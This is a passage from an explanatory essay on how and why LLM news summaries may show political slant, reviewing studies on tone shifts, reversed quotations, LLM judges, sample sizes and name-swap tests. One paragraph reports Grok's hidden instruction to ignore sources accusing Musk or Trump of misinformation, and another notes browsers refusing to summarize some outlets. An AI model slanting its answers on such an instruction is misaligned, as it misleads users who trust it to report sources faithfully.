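Alessa and colleagues measured how often summarizing changed a text's overall tone. GPT-4o-mini labelled each of the 1,000 interviews, and each summary, as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the interview's in 21.9 percent of cases for Llama-3-8B, the most consistent of the four models, and in 26.2 percent for Phi-3-mini, the least consistent.

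Nearly all of these changes were a single step, either to or from neutral. With GPT-3.5, 11.2 percent of summaries went from negative to neutral and 8.6 percent from neutral to negative, while only 0.2 percent switched between positive and negative. All four models moved summaries toward neutral somewhat more often than away from it (13.1 percent versus 11.5 percent for GPT-3.5). This is weak evidence of attenuation, in which a summary expresses a milder slant or emotion than its source.

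A change in tone does not necessarily change a summary's political slant. A gloomier summary of an interview about the rent bill would help the bill's supporters if it was gloomier about rents, and its opponents if it was gloomier about construction. Some of the apparent changes may also be errors by GPT-4o-mini, which could label two texts with the same tone differently.

Misquoting people is more serious. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) had seven LLMs write news articles from sets of ten interview statements on a political topic, with instructions to quote from the statements without distorting their meaning. Between 33 and 38 percent of the quotations, depending on the model, still reversed the speaker's position, making a left-leaning view appear right-leaning or vice versa. For every model, most reversals went from right to left. The share was 52 percent for GPT-4o and highest,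 at 67 percent, for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

The model wrote these articles from scratch, under instructions that described it as "a journalist not obligated to maintain neutrality" and allowed it to take any position. A summarizer normally starts with a finished article, in which a reporter has already attributed each quotation to its speaker, and is not invited to take sides. Reversed quotations are therefore probably much rarer in real summaries, though Yoo and Shin's experiment can't show how much rarer.

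Yoo and Shin's experiment suggests that telling a model not to distort quotations may not be enough. It also casts some doubt on the most innocent explanation, that the models misunderstood vague remarks, because all seven models reversed more quotations when the original statements expressed a view explicitly than when they only implied it. Yoo and Shin say the internal mechanism remains unclear.

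The figures depend on how GPT-4o labelled thousands of quotations. Two people checked its labels on 150 articles and agreed with them almost perfectly, but those articles were all about immigration and came from a single model.

### Adding context

A summary may also include information that was not in any of the articles. The rent article doesn't give Governor Marsh's party, so a summarizer that writes "the Democratic governor" has guessed the party or supplied it from what it learned in training. It might also add that many economists oppose rent control, or that tenants' groups blame investors for high rents. Either addition could be true and still favor one side.

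A model's training data can be out of date, so the model may give a politician a title he or she no longer holds. A system that looks up background on the web instead has to choose sources, and any slant in that choice can enter the summary even if the reader picked the original article.

Some added context is useful. For example, a reader from another state might need to know what a budget office does. Faithfulness checks treat this context the same as a slanted aside, because the article supports neither.

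Older summarizers learned to add unsupported details partly from their training examples. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) examined a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries and found that about three-quarters of the human-written summaries contained something the article did not support. The dataset's makers had removed each article's opening sentence and used it as the summary, and the rest of the article often did not repeat its details. Training a model to imitate these summaries therefore rewarded it for adding details that were not in the text. LLMs that learned summarization in other ways may do this less. There seems to be little research on whether the details that summarizers add tend to favour one party.

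### Suspected causes

Why a system has a slant is a separate question from the stage at which the slant arises. Researchers mainly suspect the text the model learned from, the human feedback that shaped it afterwards, its safety tuning and the hidden instructions that a product's designers give it. Experimental evidence indicates that some of these can shift a model's political output, but very little of it comes from summarization, so the role of these factors in news summaries is largely an inference.

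Some of the best evidence on where slant enters concerns training text. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further trained existing language models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire moved in the corresponding direction. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied governments' influence over training text. For China, they found that extra training on state-coordinated media made a model's answers about the country's leaders and institutions more favourable.

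These experiments show that partisan text can change a model's answers, but not that it causes the slant in a particular commercial summarizer. Testing that would require retraining the model on different text, which outsiders can't do because companies generally don't release their training data.

Models also pick up associations with the names of outlets. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, showed LLMs the same articles under different outlets' names, and the models' judgments of the articles' politics shifted with the name. Their tasks included news summarization. The finding is relevant to browser features that summarize pages, since a news page usually has the outlet's name at the top.

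After the initial training, people give feedback by comparing pairs of answers and choosing the better one. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the LLM to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer one side's arguments, the LLM could learn to favor those arguments too.

*Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, by Trhlík and Stenetorp, provides some evidence that this later training matters. Nine LLMs wrote 56,700 articles from descriptions of 2,100 human-written news articles. Models tuned to follow instructions showed a consistent political bias and differed significantly from models without such tuning. But tuning usually combines feedback, worked examples and safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

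A political lean could also develop even if the people giving feedback had no political preference. Fulay and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. The models still tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. Nobody seems to have tested whether this effect carries over to news summaries.

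A chatbot's political lean may not carry over to its summaries in a simple way. In Yoo and Shin's experiment, GPT-4o chose the left-leaning statement in 98 percent of paired comparisons, yet 47 percent of the articles it wrote were right-leaning. The opinions it was given to quote evidently had a large effect on the articles. A summarizer is tied even more closely to its source, so a strong lean in a chatbot's answers is a poor guide to its summaries.

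The evidence that safety tuning introduces slant is weaker. Companies train models to avoid offensive language and to be careful with disputed political questions, which could plausibly lead a summarizer to soften a harsh column or leave out an inflammatory quotation. If one party's politicians used harsher language, the softening would affect that party more. There doesn't seem to be a published test that compares summaries of political news from the same model with and without safety tuning. Xia and colleagues dropped some outlets from their study because browsers systematically refused to summarize them, but these refusals are ambiguous evidence because a company might also refuse for legal or commercial reasons.

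Hidden instructions are much easier to test, because a researcher can add or remove a sentence and run the same model again. They have also affected a real product. In February 2025, users of Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered that its instructions told it to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, who led engineering at xAI, confirmed this and said that an employee had added the instruction without approval and that the company had removed it. Users could find it because Grok revealed its instructions when asked, which many other products try to prevent.

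## Why one summary rarely reveals a slant

Grok's users could read the instruction about Musk and Trump, but someone who suspects a news summarizer of favouring a party usually has only the summary, which is weak evidence. The reader can't see what else the summarizer could have written, people disagree about which texts are slanted, and even a summarizer that treats the parties alike will produce some one-sided summaries.

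### The missing comparison

A reader can check the source article to see what a summary left out, but not whether the summarizer favours a party. To judge that, the reader would also need the summarizer's version of the same story with the parties' roles swapped. Readers don't normally have this second summary because the swapped article doesn't exist.

Readers may not even feel that anything is missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave people different amounts of information about the same decision. As ScienceBlog describes the experiment, 1,261 Americans read about a fictional school that was short of water. One group read only the reasons for merging it with a school that had enough, another read only the reasons for keeping the schools separate, and a third read both. People with half the story assumed that they knew enough to decide,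 and their decisions depended heavily on which half they had. They were also more confident than people with the whole story, Fletcher said in *Think Your Opinion Must Be Right?*

Many participants were willing to change their minds once they read the other half, but a summary doesn't come with the material it left out. The British Psychological Society suggests that future studies look at topics people already know well or feel strongly about. A housing lawyer reading about the rent cap would probably wonder about construction even if the summary didn't mention it.

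Finding an omission does not establish a slant either, because every summary omits most of its article. Of the rent article's 12 sentences, three help the bill's supporters, three help its opponents, and the other six can be treated as neutral for simplicity. There are 220 ways to choose three of the 12 sentences, and 128 of them include something for one side and nothing for the other. A program that picked three sentences at random would therefore write a one-sided summary 58 percent of the time. If it picked six, the figure would fall to 18 percent. Real summarizers don't choose at random, but a very short summary of a two-sided story can easily be one-sided for reasons unrelated to politics.

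### Partisans judging the same report

Two readers who have both the article and the summary may still disagree about whether the summary is fair. People with strong opinions tend to regard balanced coverage as biased against their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Lebanon. The students rated the programmes' treatment of Israel from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. The average rating was 2.9 among the 68 pro-Israeli students and 6.7 among the 27 pro-Arab students.

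Vallone and colleagues found evidence of two causes. The first is that partisans who think the facts overwhelmingly support their side will find a balanced report unfair, because it treats what they see as a weak case as a respectable one. A tenants' organizer might agree that a summary gives one argument for the rent cap and one against it, and object for that reason. The second is that the students disagreed about what the programmes contained. Pro-Arab students thought that 42 percent of the references to Israel were favourable and 26 percent unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16 and 57 percent. After the researchers adjusted for this disagreement, the two groups still differed over how biased the programmes were.

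In both partisan groups, students who said they knew more about the conflict perceived more bias against their side. The neutral students' ratings do not settle which group was right. Their average was 3.8, closer to that of the pro-Israeli students, but the neutral students who knew more about the conflict gave ratings about midway between the two partisan groups. Vallone and colleagues also had no independent measure of the programmes' fairness.

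The effect does not appear with every story. When the same researchers showed people articles about Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan after the 1980 election, they found no general tendency to perceive hostile bias, and few participants still felt strongly about either man. According to *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, the effect is strongest when the issue is divisive, the reader is personally involved and the report seems to have a vast, easily swayed audience. Summaries of routine council business probably provoke it much less than summaries about abortion do.

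The Stanford study also found an unusually large gap between the two sides' ratings, 2.24 standard deviations. That was the largest of 46 measurements from 23 studies combined in *The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020), a University of Vienna master's thesis, and later studies tended to find smaller gaps. The average was 0.67, which is still substantial. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a randomly chosen partisan will rate a report as less friendly to his or her side than a randomly chosen opponent does about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if partisanship made no difference. *Visual Attention and Hostile Media Perception in TikTok War News* (Du, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still describes the effect as robust.

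Most of these studies used full articles or broadcasts. *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions* (Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz, 2022) used texts about as short as a summary. In one of its experiments, 817 Americans read a neutral report of up to about 600 characters under the name of either CNN or Fox News. When the report was about a police officer killing a civilian, conservatives who saw CNN's name perceived more bias than liberals did. The most liberal and most conservative readers differed by about one point on a five-point scale. Under Fox's name, there was almost no difference. When the report was about an officer saving someone's life, changing the outlet's name had no significant effect.

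Some of the bias readers perceive in a browser summary may therefore come from their opinion of the outlet. An AI label, by contrast, may make them perceive less bias. In *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025), 1,197 Americans read a balanced article about gun regulation, which the researchers attributed to a journalist, to AI or to both. People perceived less hostile bias when they thought AI had written the article, except those who already had a positive attitude toward AI. The experiments took place in autumn 2022, and attitudes may have changed a lot since. If the finding holds for summaries, though, some readers will be less suspicious of a slanted summary because AI wrote it.

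### When Democrats and Republicans agree

Individual judgments of slant can be unreliable, but a large number of them can still be informative. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had Americans compare anonymous answers from different LLMs and judge their slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 political topics.

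Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies studied, and Democrats perceived a milder one in models from seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which were close to neutral.

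The hostile media effect can't easily explain this result, because it would lead Democrats to perceive a slant to the right. Something in the answers probably did lean left. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round that covered the major models available by late summer 2025. Republicans again perceived more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats perceived it in three of five models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest for quality.

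These people had advantages that a reader of one summary lacks. They compared two answers side by side, and the researchers could pool more than 7,000 judgments per model. They were also judging opinions rather than summaries. On the death penalty, for example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A summary of an abolitionist column might omit those subjects and still be faithful to the column. Hall also concedes that users can see a wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted.

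What people have heard about a model can also influence their judgments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers exposed some people to claims that ChatGPT was biased against their party and then had them talk with it. Afterwards, both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to say it was biased against their side. A reader who has followed the arguments about "woke AI" may therefore notice slant in a summary that another reader would find unremarkable.

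### Language models as judges

Human labellers disagree and are expensive to hire, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that labels texts. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine LLMs label political news. They used 12,000 articles, split equally among left, centre and right according to labels from AllSides, a company that rates media bias. Each model received an article's title and text, plus a few labelled examples, and chose one of the three labels.

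Guessing would have produced an accuracy of 33 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 48.0 percent, followed by GPT-5 with 47.5. Grok 4 scored 42.9 percent. Among models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 led with 40.8 percent, while Ministral 3 scored 33.5, about the same as guessing. Kennedy and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses. With equal numbers of the three labels, it is

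κ = (accuracy − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3).

For Claude, this is 0.22, meaning that it covered 22 percent of the distance between guessing and perfect agreement with the labels.

Most of the models, including all the commercial ones, used the label "centre" too often. The commercial models other than DeepSeek also largely agreed with one another, so when three of them give a summary the same label, they may all be making the same mistake.

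Some of the errors may come from the labels rather than the models. An article can have a "left" label without much in its text to show why, and Kennedy and colleagues treat the AllSides labels as a practical reference rather than the truth. Still, a model whose ratings differ from the labels on more than half of full articles is not a good way to decide whether one short summary is slanted.

In a second test, the models summarized 1,000 other articles in about 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. They summarized each article four times, once each with instructions to be faithful, left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro labelled all the summaries. The table shows the percentage of the commercial models' summaries whose label matched the instruction or, for the faithful summaries, the source article's label.

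| Model | Faithful | Left | Centrist | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6 | 84.5 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9 | 51.9 | 95.2 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5 | 64.4 | 95.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 60.5 |
| Grok 4 | 44.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 83.4 |

Grok was the best at writing slanted summaries when asked, in both directions. All five models were better at writing left-leaning summaries than right-leaning ones, and the downloadable models hardly ever succeeded at right-leaning ones. When a summary didn't have the requested slant, Gemini nearly always labelled it "centre" rather than the opposite side.

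The faithful summaries are the closest to what an ordinary reader gets, and only 41 to 44 percent of them had the same label as their source article. Summarizing may have removed the slant, or Gemini may have failed to recognize it. Gemini's kappa on the full articles was 0.205, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 47 percent, so the scores would probably have been low even if the summaries had preserved every article's slant. The high scores for centrist summaries are also suspect, because a judge that overuses "centre" will be right about most of them.

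Kennedy and colleagues did not have people label the summaries, and they say their results should be interpreted relative to the single judge they used. They also attribute the shift toward the centre to safety training, but they did not compare models with and without it.

LLM judges sometimes err away from the centre rather than toward it. The models that Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* frequently labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left articles but only 2.0 percent of far-right ones. The direction of a judge's errors may depend on the model, the labels and the instructions, so a researcher can't assume one direction and correct for it.

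LLMs can also react to changes that people ignore. In one experiment in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), an LLM replaced slanted words in left-leaning articles, but this did not significantly change how conservative readers judged the articles' bias. The researchers also told LLMs to answer as those same readers, and these LLMs did respond to the changes. This suggests that an LLM judge could report a difference in slant between an article and its summary that few readers would notice. Hall also found that LLMs' ratings of slant often differed from Americans' ratings of the same answers.

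Having people check an LLM's labels is sensible, but they should probably not see the labels first. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people saw an AI's reasoning while judging news articles. Some remained unsure which way an article leaned, and in 41 percent of cases people gave reasoning similar to the AI's. It is hard to know how many would have reached the same conclusion alone. Every audit that relies on an LLM judge, including the browser study by Xia and colleagues, needs evidence that people would label the texts similarly.

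### How little one softened article proves

Even if everyone agreed on the labels, one summary would be weak evidence of a summarizer's slant, because slant depends on how often the summarizer favors one side.

Take two imaginary summarizers. The even-handed one softens criticism of either party in 28 percent of articles. The tilted one softens criticism of Democrats in 33 percent and criticism of Republicans in 23 percent. A reader notices that a summary has softened an article's criticism of a Democrat. The tilted summarizer is more likely to have done this, but only by a ratio of

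0.33 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 1.18,

or about 1.2 to 1. If the reader had thought the two summarizers equally likely beforehand, the probability that this is the tilted one would rise from 50 to 54 percent. If the summary had kept the criticism at full strength, the probability would have fallen to 48 percent.

Collecting examples doesn't help unless the reader also counts the cases that don't fit. Given 100 articles that criticize Democrats and 100 that criticize Republicans, the even-handed summarizer will soften the criticism in about 28 of each. A Republican could then publish 28 genuine examples of it softening criticism of Democrats, and a Democrat could reply with 28 equally genuine examples of it doing the same for Republicans.

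A small sample isn't enough either. With 20 articles about each party, the tilted summarizer will on average soften 6.6 that criticize Democrats and 4.6 that criticize Republicans, a difference of two. The even-handed summarizer will produce a difference of at least two, in either direction, about 60 percent of the time by chance.

Statisticians can calculate how many articles a reliable test needs. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of finding a gap where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (the power). Du and colleagues, for example, use both figures to work out how small a difference their study could detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of softening, the number of articles needed per party is

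*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. With rates of 0.33 and 0.23, the calculation is

*n* = 7.84 × (0.2211 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 312,

so a test needs about 310 articles per party, or 620 in total. Someone who read two suitable articles a day, along with their summaries, would need about ten months. With only 50 articles per party, the test would detect the gap about one time in five.

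Smaller gaps require far more articles, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. For a gap of 5 points instead of 10, around the same average, the test needs about 1,260 articles per party. Labelling errors also increase the number of articles needed. If a judge correctly labelled 80 percent of both softened and unsoftened summaries, the measured rates would be 39.8 and 33.8 percent. The apparent gap would shrink to 6 points, and the test would need about 1,010 articles per party.

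The gaps in real summaries may well be this small. In *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) studied LLMs' summaries using 20,344 articles on five disputed issues in US politics. They found a consistent lean toward Democrats, but the largest differences were 9.49 percent on gun control and 6.14 percent on healthcare. They did not measure softened criticism, so the formula doesn't apply directly to their figures. But nobody could detect differences of that size by reading a single summary.

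### Faults that one summary can show

Some faults are so flagrant that nobody needs a tally to recognize them. Consider this summary of the rent article:

> The state House voted to cap yearly rent increases at 5 percent. Representative Paul Hendry, the Republican leader, called the bill "a promise of cheap homes."

Hendry's full phrase was "a promise of cheap homes that nobody will build." The summary cuts the last four words, which makes the bill's leading opponent sound like a supporter. Anyone with the article can verify this quickly, and Democrats and Republicans should be able to agree on it whatever they think of rent control. Yoo and Shin found many such reversals in articles they had LLMs write.

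An omission can be just as flagrant. If an article reports that a jury acquitted a senator of bribery and the summary mentions only the charges, readers will believe something the article contradicts. Leaving out the 4,000 apartments is a less clear case, because a reasonable editor with room for three sentences might do the same.

Even a flagrant fault is visible only to someone who has the source article. The shortened Hendry quotation is grammatical, correctly attributed and copied accurately as far as it goes, so nothing in the summary would prompt a reader to check the article.

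A reversed quotation proves that the summary is misleading, but not that the summarizer favours a party, because it might reverse the other party's quotations just as often. Suppose an even-handed summarizer reverses 2 percent of quotations from either party, while a slanted one reverses 3 percent of Republicans' and 1 percent of Democrats'. The slanted summarizer is only 1.5 times as likely as the even-handed one to reverse a given Republican quotation, so a single reversal is weak evidence of a slant. Reliably detecting the difference between the slanted summarizer's error rates for the two parties would take about 760 quotations from each.

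## Tests that change one thing: the politician's name or the instruction

A reader doesn't have a version of the story with the parties' roles reversed, but a researcher can write one. For the rent article, the researcher would make the bill's sponsor a Republican and its leading opponent a Democrat, and change nothing else. Any difference between the summaries of the two versions must then come from the party labels.

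This reasoning assumes that the summarizer always writes the same summary of the same text. Many LLMs choose their words partly at random, so two summaries of one unchanged article can differ. Researchers therefore have to use many articles, or summarize each copy several times, to check whether changing the label affects the summaries more than this random variation does.

Real articles about each party differ in more than the politicians' names, so comparing their summaries is easier but doesn't isolate the effect of the name. Steen and Markert found a similar problem with gender, where a summarizer can appear to favour men merely because it treats sports stories differently. In the CNN/DailyMail articles, only 14 percent of the gendered words in sports stories were female, compared with 49 percent in family stories. Similarly, in 2020 and 2021, an article about Donald Trump was more likely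 to concern impeachment, and one about Joe Biden was more likely to concern infrastructure.

### Swapping Trump and Biden

Zhou and Tan avoided this problem with entity replacement, which means swapping one politician's name for another's in an article and comparing the summaries of the two versions. They used English-language online news from 2020 and 2021. About 63 percent of the articles that mentioned any US politician mentioned Trump, Biden or both. They kept 157,648 articles that mentioned only Trump and 85,952 that mentioned only Biden. Articles that mentioned both men would not have worked, because replacing one name would have left two Bidens or two Trumps in the story.

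A program then replaced every form of the name, so that "Donald J. Trump", for example, became "Joe R. Biden". Zhou and Tan also made versions with Barack Obama and George W. Bush, because a difference between the Trump and Biden summaries could come from something unusual about either man. If the Trump summaries also differ from the Obama and Bush ones, the explanation probably has to do with Trump.

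The four summarizers tested predate today's LLMs. PreSumm is extractive, while BART, Pegasus and ProphetNet are abstractive. The abstractive ones were all last trained on CNN/DailyMail articles published between 2007 and 2015.

For an overall comparison of two summaries, Zhou and Tan used a similarity ratio,

similarity = 2*M* ÷ *T*,

where *M* is the number of matching words, in order, and *T* is the total number of words in both summaries. Take these two invented summaries:

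> Trump signed the bill on Monday, drawing praise from builders.

> Biden signed the bill on Monday despite objections from landlords.

Each summary has ten words, and six of those words match ("signed the bill on Monday" and "from"), so the ratio is 12/20, or 0.6. Identical summaries score 1, and summaries with no words in common score 0. The ratio measures how much the wording changed, but it would be the same if the praise had gone to Biden and the objections to Trump.

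They therefore also counted particular words, including the politician's name, "administration" and "Vice President". They divided each count by the length of the summary because the abstractive summaries tended to be slightly longer when the article was about Trump.

Finally, they ran paired t-tests. For each article, a paired test takes the difference *d* between the rate in one summary and the rate in the other, and then calculates

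*t* = (average of *d*) ÷ (*s* ÷ √*n*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of articles. A value of *t* far from zero means that chance is an unlikely explanation. Because the test compares each article only with its own copy, it doesn't matter that some articles mention the president far more often than others.

### What changed in the summaries

PreSumm's summaries changed least, as one would expect of a program that can only copy sentences. ProphetNet's changed most.

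When only the president's name was changed in the same articles, the three abstractive summarizers named Trump less often than the other presidents. For example, Pegasus's summary of a story about President Biden signing a memorandum on cyber security named him twice and included his warning that a major cyber attack could lead to a "real shooting war". When the article said Trump instead, the summary did not name the president and instead included the fact that private companies own almost 90 percent of critical infrastructure.

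The abstractive summarizers also used "administration" less when the article was about Trump. Zhou and Tan take this as a sign that the summaries portray him more as an individual acting alone and less as the head of a government. But PreSumm did the opposite on articles from 2021, so the result depends partly on the summarizer.

"Vice President" appeared more often with Biden's name in nearly all comparisons, even in articles from 2021, when he was president. Pegasus turned a report that Snapchat had suspended Trump's account into a summary about "Vice President Joe Biden's Snapchat account".

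The differences were larger in articles that centred on the politician. Zhou and Tan compared the quarter of articles whose summaries changed most with the quarter whose summaries changed least. The politician's name was much more frequent in the first group, as were "impeachment" in the Trump articles and "infrastructure" in the Biden articles. Words like "county", "city" and "police" were typical of the second group. A story about a local police force may mention the president once, so replacing the name changes little of the text being summarized.

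Zhou and Tan use "bias" to mean a significant difference in how the summaries represent the politicians, and they reject the reading that the summaries are "anti-Trump/anti-conservative". Their checks support this caution, because a general slant against Republicans would not produce the results for Bush, who is also a Republican. The abstractive summarizers named him more often than Trump, and two of them, BART and ProphetNet, also named him more often than Biden.

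Being named less is not necessarily a disadvantage either. ProphetNet's summary of an article about a worldwide shortage of computer chips didn't mention Trump, which spared him some blame. When the article named Biden instead, the summary said that his administration's actions against Chinese chip factories had made the shortage worse. In another example, BART's summary of an opinion piece included the claim that Trump was partly to blame for the attack on the Capitol. The summary of the Biden version was kinder, mentioning only the disrespect that people had shown "the current administration". Counts of names can't show which of these patterns is more common.

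### Problems with swapping famous names

Swapping the names made some articles describe events that never happened. In one, Trump's wife and infant daughter died in a car accident in 1972, shortly before he joined the Senate. In another, Biden had a second impeachment trial. A third named the ghostwriter of "Biden: The Art of the Deal". A summarizer trained on real news may handle such details oddly because they conflict with its training data. The difference between the two summaries could then result from that conflict rather than from bias for or against either politician.

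Steen and Markert acknowledge a similar limitation in their gender tests, where a new first name could contradict history. When they changed the names in old news articles, some models sometimes used the original name in the summary, such as Mikhail Gorbachev or Richard Nixon, even though it no longer appeared in the text.

Accurate facts learned in training can also produce a difference. Biden was vice president during most of the period that the summarizers' final training articles covered, so linking him with that title fit the training data. In summaries of news from 2021, the title was outdated and might mislead readers, but it is hard to say which party it would help. The result for "administration" may have a similar cause, since articles from 2007 to 2015 would have mentioned the Bush and Obama administrations often and a Trump administration hardly ever. Zhou and Tan accept that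 treating politicians differently "may indicate a nuanced model", but they don't think this justifies every difference.

With 157,648 articles, even very small effects can be statistically significant. The square root of the sample size is about 397, so an average difference of only 0.005 standard deviations is enough at the usual 5 percent level. Zhou and Tan's strictest category, for results with a probability below 10⁻²⁰ of arising by chance, requires a difference of only about 0.024 standard deviations. If the difference in mentions of a name varied between articles with a standard deviation of 2 per 100 words, 0.024 standard deviations would amount to roughly one extra mention in every 40 summaries of 50 words. The real effects may be much larger, but the paper reports only their direction and significance, so readers would have to work out their size from the code and data released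 with it.

Small effects can still matter when millions of people read the summaries. Zhou and Tan also point out that someone could exploit the differences by replacing Trump's name with Biden's before summarizing an article, then changing it back in the summary. But a statistically significant result shows only that the name made some difference. Showing political harm also requires evidence of how large the difference was and whom it favoured.

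### Swaps with less famous names

Ordinary names avoid many of these problems, because a model has no information about most people called Melissa or Robert. Steen and Markert made 20 versions of each of 683 newswire articles, for a total of 13,660, changing first names, pronouns and titles so that half the people in each version were men and half were women. Each summary therefore had limited space for both the men and the women in its article.

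They looked mainly for inclusion bias, which exists if belonging to a group changes a person's chance of appearing in the summary. The score is the ratio of the two groups' odds of appearing, minus 1. If a summarizer includes 60 percent of the women in its articles and 50 percent of the men, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5, for women and 50/50, or 1, for men, so the score is 0.5. A summarizer without inclusion bias scores 0.

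All seven models Steen and Markert tested, including three versions of Meta's Llama 2, scored between 0.00 and 0.04. A result near zero could also mean the test doesn't work, so they told one version of Llama 2 to focus on women. Its score rose from 0.04 to 0.71. Researchers could easily add this kind of check to political tests by telling a summarizer to favour one party and seeing whether the score changes.

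The summaries did show other kinds of bias. When models added people the article did not mention, 81 to 94 percent of those whose gender the researchers could identify were men. In 23 cases, one version of BART described women appointed to powerful positions as the "first woman" or "first female" to hold them, but it used "first man" only once. So a summarizer can give two groups equal space and still describe them differently.

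Gender is easier to test than party because a first name usually indicates a person's gender but not their party. To test for political bias, one could swap the party labels of obscure politicians, as in the reversed rent article. This would be less likely to contradict the model's training data than swapping the labels of well-known politicians, but some articles would still become implausible, such as one in which every Republican voted for rent control.

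Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, kept real politicians but chose the surrounding text more carefully. They selected 450 sentences from European news in which changing the name would not create a falsehood. This ruled out phrases like "US President Donald Trump", because most politicians have never held that office. They then put the names of 1,319 politicians into each sentence and had seven LLMs label the attitude toward the person as positive, neutral or negative. Across six languages, this produced nearly 25 million labels.

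An unbiased model would give a sentence the same label whatever the name. To measure departures from this, they used entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of names that received each label. If every name gets "positive", *H* is 0. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 if half the names get "positive" and half get "neutral".

Every model gave inconsistent labels in every language. Labels were more favourable for politicians of the left, centre-left and centre than for those of the right and far right. Larger models showed stronger biases than smaller ones from the same family. Using invented names reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it, which suggests that names affect labels to some extent even when a model has no information about the person.

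*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports a similar result. LLMs voted for or against real parliamentary motions, first with no party named and then with the same motion attributed to different parties. Naming a party moved some votes toward support and others toward opposition. The shifts toward opposition were stronger, more consistent and more closely aligned with ideology.

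Neither experiment involved summaries. A model that labels a sentence or casts a vote has to make a judgment, whereas a summarizer can avoid one by repeating what the article reports. These results make it more plausible that a politician's name could affect an LLM's summary, but they don't show how often it does.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Zhou and Tan's experiment using a current LLM. The closest test seems to be by Park and Kim, who changed the outlet's name instead of the politician's.

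Researchers had LLMs summarize 450 news articles under the names of outlets such as the *Guardian*, the BBC or Fox News, then labelled the sentiment toward the people and organizations mentioned in each summary. Compared with summaries written without an outlet's name, the share of people and organizations portrayed negatively changed by an average of 12 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. The share portrayed positively changed by 5 to 8 points.

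These averages count every change as positive, whether the share rose or fell, so random variation alone would produce a figure above zero. Park and Kim's settings allowed some randomness in word choice, which may account for part of the change. The direction of the changes is less clear than their size. According to a separate classifier, summaries by Google's Gemma 2 moved toward the politics of the named outlet, but those by some other models did not. In a small check with ten articles, four of five people perceived a change in political stance more than half the time.

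When an article was attributed to the wrong outlet, one model, Llama 3.3, sometimes did not follow its instructions and added a note that the article's stance did not match the outlet. Newer models may be even better at recognizing false attributions. This would also make Trump–Biden swaps harder to interpret, because a model may summarize an article differently if it recognizes signs of alteration.

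*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tests more recent models: GPT-5, two Claude models and two small open models. The models summarized 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another LLM then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech. The summaries represented speakers from left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they left out less of what those speakers had said. Misrepresentation played a smaller part.

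This study examines inclusion bias but does not use a swap. The speeches were real, so the parties differed in what they said and how they said it. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the party comparison for speaking order, which had a large effect in most of the models. They did not adjust it for language, although they found that speakers of languages other than English were less faithfully represented. A party with many English-speaking members could therefore have an advantage unrelated to its politics. Attributing the same speech to members of different parties would remove this problem.

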